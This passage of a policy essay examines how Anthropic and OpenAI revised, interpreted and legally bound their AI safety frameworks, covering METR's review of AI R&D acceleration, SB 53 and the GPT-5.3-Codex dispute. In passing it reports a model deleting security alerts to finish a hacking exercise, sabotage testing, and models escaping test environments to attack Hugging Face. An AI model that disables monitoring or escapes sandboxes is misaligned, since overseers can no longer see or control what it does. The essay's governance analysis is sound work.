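Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to pause unilaterally could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but says it was likely enough to prepare for.

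The argument is serious, and some other companies have also weakened their pledges. Its weakness is that every developer can make it. If each expects the others to continue, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer to. The conditional promises in the appendix are meant to help, since a competitor that takes strong precautions can count on Anthropic to match them. But these promises require evidence about competitors that Anthropic says it will often lack, and it would then have to use its own judgement.

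Anthropic's second reason was that it had found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. It recognises that people will disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. By Anthropic's own account, then, the policy needs a forum that does not yet exist. Until there is one, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy.

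### A promise, a plan and a model for legislation

Readers used the policy for different purposes, but all of them could find the same basic structure in every version: dangerous abilities, corresponding precautions and a named officer in charge.

People who worried about catastrophic risk treated Anthropic's scaling policy as a promise. They could ask whether a new model had passed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready, and expect Anthropic to stop if the safeguards were not. Critics therefore called version 3.0 a broken promise. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had anticipated this criticism, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but admitted, speaking personally, that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

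Inside the company, the policy was also a management tool. Anthropic lists among the policy's successes that it was a "forcing function", making several teams do difficult work by a certain point when they had other priorities. A manager can use a plan this way even if the board may change it next year, and a target that proves impossible is only an inconvenience. Seen this way, the revisions of 2024 and 2025 were routine updates.

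Lawmakers used the policy as a model. Anthropic had wanted it to be "exportable" from the start, and GovAI writes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators can borrow the idea of thresholds whether or not Anthropic keeps any particular promise. But if a law requires a company to follow a framework that the company wrote and is free to rewrite, the company can change its own legal duties. Anthropic now meets such legal requirements through a separate compliance framework.

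It is partly fair to call the pause commitment a broken promise. No public evidence shows that Anthropic reached the point at which it had to pause and then carried on. It withdrew the promise openly, published its reasons and kept the old versions online. However, it withdrew the promise two weeks after writing that it could barely rule out one of its thresholds, and a promise of restraint matters most when keeping it is about to require a sacrifice. Reading the policy as a plan fits the text best, because the policy openly included a revision clause. On that reading, outsiders should never have given the pause much weight, but Anthropic did little to discourage them while the stronger impression helped its reputation.

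No one who had relied on the pause could object to its removal in a forum with the power to stop it. The board approved the change and only had to consult the trust.

### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) shows in detail how this works. Anthropic worries that AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner than anyone had prepared for.

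| Version | Date | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically accelerates the growth of models' effective scale |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to AI's overall capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
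| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of progress |

In version 3.4, Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

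Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

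Anthropic added a further restriction in July. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wanted to detect the start of a runaway process. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

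### What METR saw

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them. The report also did not address the possibility that AI might accelerate research substantially before fully automating it.

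*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the corresponding passage in the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted what readers most needed to know, how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

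METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then.

METR could write this because it had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models,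 but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR's main estimate was that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

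METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These numbers are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The central figure of 1.9 is just below double, but double is well within the interval. METR measured tasks with clear answers, whereas the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. A sceptic could point to the 1.4 figure and wait for another model or two before accepting that conclusion.

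Outsiders also could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help other developers speed up their own work. This is a good reason if the material really would do that, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore had to trust METR's reading of evidence that experts who had seen it were unsure how to interpret.

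The terms were at least better than those of another METR review a few weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer is still a weak forum if the company can block publication, even if it chooses not to.

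### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. To do this in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

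*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's statements about whether the threshold had been met. In its first amendment to the filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

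Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy allows this because it defines crossing the threshold in two ways. In the table, Anthropic crosses it by observing or expecting a faster pace, while in the rules on outside review, a *model* crosses it and becomes "highly capable". If no existing model is highly capable, Anthropic could acknowledge the threshold to investors without being strictly required to have its next risk report reviewed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to avoid a review, and it had just given METR access for eleven weeks. But the policy can be read either way on whether a review is required, and Anthropic's own officer would choose the reading.

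Crossing the threshold also had few automatic effects on development. Under the first policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if its safeguards at a new level were inadequate. In version 3.4, Anthropic's own plans for this threshold consist of measures it was already pursuing, and it has to delay only under the conditions in the appendix. One condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, which would be hard to show because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

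An investor could even welcome the acceleration that the safety policy treats as an early warning, since in a prospectus it is a sign that the business is working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. He also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

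### Whether securities law makes the claim answerable

Anthropic faces more serious consequences for a false sentence in the S-1 than for the same sentence in a risk report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact when it took effect, or omitted a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The SEC can also take action. A company therefore has strong reasons to correct its filing before the sale, as Anthropic did twice in about two weeks. METR published its findings in the same period, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's candour was due to legal risk.

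Anthropic told investors what it had determined based on its expectations. This is a statement of opinion, which limits what a court could do with it. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and so misleads a reasonable investor. Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

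To judge whether investors had been misled, a court might have to decide what "observe or expect" and "double the rate of progress" mean in the safety policy. It would not be bound by the Anthropic officer's interpretation, and it could order the company to produce the evidence that METR's readers cannot see. Securities law could thus indirectly give the policy the settled interpretation it has lacked since 2023. Once the shares are trading, investors can also sue over misleading statements in system cards and risk reports, but for those claims they must prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

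But a court would ask only whether buyers had lost money because they were misled. If Anthropic understated how fast its models were improving, its shareholders may well have gained. People who own no shares cannot sue under these rules, however much danger they are in, and no shareholder could use the rules to make Anthropic slow down because it had met its threshold. The rules therefore make Anthropic more accountable for what its claim tells the market, but do little to hold it to the claim as a safety commitment.

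Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could demand the redacted evidence and question the company's executives. It could not make the company follow the recommendations in its own policy unless Congress made them law.

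## GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence under California law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and makes those frameworks legally binding. The law took effect in January 2026. By 10 February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it, in a dispute that centered on one row of a table.

### How SB 53 turns a framework into a duty

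SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the law's duties apply to this group.

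A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

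The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own practices and gives public bodies some means of checking them. They note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. This matters because a company only has to do what its framework says, so one that promises to "consider" outside review can comply without ever commissioning it.

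A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic entries, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, resemble those of a model card. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outsiders were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains all this.

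These rules would have narrowed two of the arguments made in 2025. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could still have called Gemini 2.5 Pro an experiment, but it would have had to argue that evaluation was the main purpose of offering the model to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by pointing to its own better models, because the test is the amount of computing power. Outsiders would have had trouble checking that amount, though, because companies rarely disclose it.

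The law also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption does not protect a company that fails to follow its framework, even if it sincerely believed that it was complying.

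A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report a safety incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited statement. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Amendments had cut this limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For the smallest company that can face a penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be higher because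 the law does not specify whether a failure that lasts for months is one violation or many. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

### The High cybersecurity row

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) came out before California passed SB 53. It covers three categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. For each threshold, a table lists the capability that would cross it, the severe harm that could result and, in the last column, "risk-specific safeguard guidelines".

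A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI describes two risks at this level. The first is that attackers could automate and multiply the kinds of attack that already happen. OpenAI's description of the second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without a person directing it. This second risk is that a model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which might leave OpenAI unable to keep track of any of the other risks.

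In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires secure storage of the model, protection against malicious users before it releases the model to others, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The last requirement is the disputed one. It concerns a model that causes harm on its own while OpenAI's staff are using it, and it does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the neighbouring column's description of the risk.

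Everyone in this dispute used the same row and agreed on what most of it meant. OpenAI's safety staff used it to work out which protections a model needed. Outside critics used it to check whether OpenAI had provided them. Under SB 53, the attorney general could now use it as a legal standard, although OpenAI had written it as a voluntary policy.

### The release and the accusation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting weaknesses in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considers passing all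 three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. It treated the model as High because "we cannot rule out the possibility".

OpenAI described its protections against malicious users at length, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities. It wrote much less about misalignment. Five months earlier, it had started to monitor its staff's use of such models, but this monitoring was after the fact and could not prevent harm. OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report to argue that its protections are sufficient, and it conceded that the monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

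In a note that followed, OpenAI wrote, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous." It said readers could think that any internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity ability required the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when this ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

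The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, did not accept the explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group alleged GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the High threshold but OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 required so little. A company could choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it did not violate it or lie about it.

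OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan.

### Where the readings differ

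The table shows whether the framework requires misalignment safeguards under each reading, assuming that OpenAI is using the model internally on a large scale.

| Cybersecurity level | Long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | Absent, present or unknown | No | No |
| High | Absent | Yes, but evidence of absence can meet the requirement | No |
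| High | Present | Yes | Yes |
| High | Unknown | Yes | Unclear |

OpenAI's best argument comes from the word "risk-specific" in the heading of the last column. If the safeguards are risk-specific, each should respond to a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row that comes from the model itself, rather than from a malicious user, requires long-range autonomy. A model without this ability could not cause that harm, so a safeguard against it would have no purpose.

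OpenAI put one condition in the disputed requirement, "for large-scale internal deployment", so a reader would expect to find any second condition there too. Appendix C.2, which the requirement cites, also counts against OpenAI. It lists five claims that the company can use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the standard. If the standard applied only to autonomous models, this option would be of little use, because no model that needed the safeguards could qualify for it.

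Another passage, in a separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure, is harder to interpret. The row on long-range autonomy lists a "potential response", which is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any category. Taken literally, this would cover every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology, beginning with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Given the row it appears in, OpenAI may have intended it only for models with long-range autonomy, but it did not write that down either.

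The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is possible. The choice between them makes less practical difference than it might seem, and it matters most when nobody knows whether a model has long-range autonomy, as was the case with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. If good tests had shown that the model lacked this ability, OpenAI could have met the requirement under the Midas Project's reading by reporting them. If tests had shown that the model had it, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

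### Unknown autonomy

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

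Other evidence in the system card supports OpenAI's position. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attacks that required planning, making choices and recovering from setbacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

However, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that even OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

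In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI had not planned for this solution and closed the gap. The episode shows that the model could disable monitoring, which is close to the ability that worried OpenAI in the disputed row. It provides no evidence about whether the model would act against its developer, because the model was doing a hacking exercise.

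Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than the models Apollo had tested before, though the tasks were short and Apollo had explicitly told the model to sabotage another model. Apollo found low rates of deception but warned that the stronger abilities could reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had used an argument of this kind to explain why it omitted the safeguards.

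OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule this out. It had not ruled out long-range autonomy with a robust test either, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the disputed sentence.

OpenAI had some grounds for treating cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had set thresholds for cybersecurity in advance and the model had passed them, whereas no one had defined a passing score for autonomy. A developer that assumed the worst about every ability it could not measure would need the strictest safeguards for almost every model. However, OpenAI promises in its framework to treat any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may bring out more.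 Weak results on substitute tests are therefore poor evidence that an ability is absent. OpenAI could reasonably say that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, but that does not show that the model lacked it.

### Who could settle the meaning

The ambiguity need not prevent accountability, even though OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, adopted the reading that suited it and carried on. Courts regularly decide what much vaguer terms mean, such as "reasonable care" or "material breach". Here a judge would have to choose between two definite readings of one table row, using an appendix as a guide. The judge could also order OpenAI to produce drafts and internal messages that show how its staff understood the row before February. Some of that evidence might favour OpenAI, for instance if its safety team had always applied the autonomy condition.

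The evidence would also help show whether the ambiguity was accidental or deliberate. OpenAI's claim that it had "recently realized" the problem suggests careless drafting. Deliberate vagueness would be what Eisenberg calls strategic ambiguity, but nothing public indicates that OpenAI planned it. Unlike the flexible range of climate sensitivity, the unclear wording does not seem to have helped anyone cooperate before the dispute. OpenAI could have added the condition to the requirement at any time without losing another group's agreement.

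A court could resolve the ambiguity, but only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project and Encode can complain, but neither they nor a customer can sue for penalties. The law creates no procedure for asking an agency, before a release, what a framework means. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, but SB 53 gives it no power to rule on the wording of a framework.

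OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when the case is ambiguous, and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In practice, OpenAI's reading prevailed in February because no one outside the company had ruled on it.

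According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether they were complying with their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law contains no such requirement. Auditors would have had to decide each year what the framework required. Their conclusions would not have bound a court, but they might have found the missing condition before a release depended on it.

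Ambiguity still matters to an enforcer. An attorney general can expect to win a case over a clear breach, but suing over an unclear sentence means risking a loss in the state's first case to seek a penalty of perhaps $1 million. Enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra, so a judgement on GPT-5.3-Codex would probably come long after most users had stopped using the model. The judgement's value would be its effect on the next framework.

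California could answer such questions earlier without opening the courts to everyone. In securities regulation, a company can describe a planned transaction to the SEC's staff and ask whether they would recommend enforcement action over it. A state office could answer similar questions about safety frameworks and publish its answers. The office would need technical staff, and companies would complain about delays. But OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before or during the release, when it could have asked such an office about it.

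SB 53 already provides a simpler remedy. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to the requirement, published the revised framework with a justification and then released the model. Instead, it put its interpretation in a note near the end of a long system card. If the note only explains what the framework always meant, OpenAI did not have to do more. But if the note narrowed the requirement, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI then had 30 days to publish the modified framework "clearly and conspicuously".

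### Reading a text against its drafter

Contract law has a rule for cases like this, called *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"). If a term is still unclear after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. California's Civil Code has a version of this rule. Courts often apply the rule to insurance policies, because the insurer writes the whole text and the customer can only accept or refuse it.

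A safety framework is not a contract, and members of the public have not bought anything under it. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a framework, though it provides that courts should construe the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, which include transparency and public trust. The attorney general could argue that people can only trust a framework if it means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. But the clause concerns the wording of the act, and a court might decline to apply it to OpenAI's framework.

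The reasons behind the contract rule apply strongly to frameworks. OpenAI alone wrote the sentence, could change it at any time and knew better than anyone which models would test it, while readers had no chance to negotiate. Contract courts also give little weight to an intention that one side kept to itself, and OpenAI explained what it meant only when it released the model. If companies could rely on such explanations, they would have less reason to find and correct unclear sentences in advance.

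OpenAI could reply that a penalty is different from a contract dispute. Courts are reluctant to punish someone under a rule whose meaning was uncertain, since people need fair warning of what the law forbids. This principle protects people from unclear rules made by the state, so it is less persuasive when the company wrote the rule itself and could have corrected it. The court could still take an honest mistake into account when setting the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. For OpenAI's public statements, good faith might be a complete defence. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework but had not illegally misled anyone by claiming to have followed it.

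A bigger problem is that companies could respond to strict readings by promising less. SB 53 would do little to stop this, because it only requires a framework to describe how the company approaches the ten topics. Anthropic relaxed requirements that it had missed in 2024, when no law obliged it to follow them. OpenAI could likewise replace the disputed requirement with a statement that it considers misalignment when planning internal use, which would be less ambiguous about what OpenAI must do but would require almost nothing.

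The rule also works only for some kinds of unclear language. It can help a judge choose between "all High models" and "High models with long-range autonomy", but it offers little help with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which may have no definite stricter reading.

Interpreting a framework against the company that wrote it makes sense as a last resort, when two definite readings remain and the company could easily have specified which one it meant. The disputed row fits this description well. To keep companies from promising less, California would also have to set minimum contents for frameworks, for example by requiring each company to state which safeguards it will apply when it cannot tell whether a model has a dangerous ability.

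### What the attorney general has done since

In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

Bonta did act after OpenAI's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. His office opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), says it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California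 laws more broadly. Around the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert suggested that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by making things harder for competitors, and could also help it present itself as a safety advocate after the Hugging Face attack.

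On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives the fullest account. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

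Johnson mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so his account gives no reason to treat the lawsuit as a test of the February accusation. The two are related, however, because OpenAI's concern in the disputed row was models that get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and the lawsuit is about models that escaped from test environments. This shows that the risk behind the requirement was realistic, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because a later model's abilities are not evidence about an earlier one.

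A court can also decide a public nuisance claim without interpreting what OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework, because a public nuisance is, broadly, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety. The accusation of deceptive claims is closer to the February dispute, since courts usually judge such claims by how the public would likely understand them. If the state relies on OpenAI's statements about its safeguards, what the company meant by them may matter less than what people reasonably believed.

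## Separate documents for the company and for the law

In its accusation, The Midas Project assumed that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI designated a different document for that purpose, publishing a compliance framework for regulators and keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. Anthropic had made the same division the previous December. A regulator and a campaigner may now quote different documents by the same company about the same danger, but the company risks a penalty under SB 53 only for breaking the compliance framework.

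### Anthropic's legal text follows its voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

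Anthropic's compliance framework sorts models into tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. It also describes how the company protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. The voluntary policy commits Anthropic to the roadmap and the risk reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that Congress make risk reports compulsory, which would go further than the laws of California and New York.

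Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework share some thresholds. Anthropic has tended to change the voluntary policy first, so revisions to it are in effect drafts of the legal text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces the compliance framework's list of changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May and in the compliance framework on 8 June. It redefined the threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July and in the compliance framework on 24 July. Each time, Anthropic remained legally bound by the older definition for about two weeks.

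Outsiders can check the history of Anthropic's voluntary policy more easily than that of its compliance framework. Anthropic keeps every version of the policy online, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the first three versions of the framework from the website that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's summaries of its changes to the framework, but they cannot compare the texts.

At least one promise moved from the voluntary document to the legal one. In version 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic said it would develop plans to audit its security, which it expected to include checks on a sample of its controls and attacks by testers with a reputation in the industry. Version 3.0 omits this passage, and Zhu found its nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not mention the move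 when it explained version 3.0. The attorney general can enforce the new sentence, but it is less exact. He could act if Anthropic never tested its controls, but would struggle to show that a particular test was too weak.

### OpenAI's legal text is the looser one

When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The table compares the two texts.

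| Topic | In both | Only in the Preparedness Framework | Only in the Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
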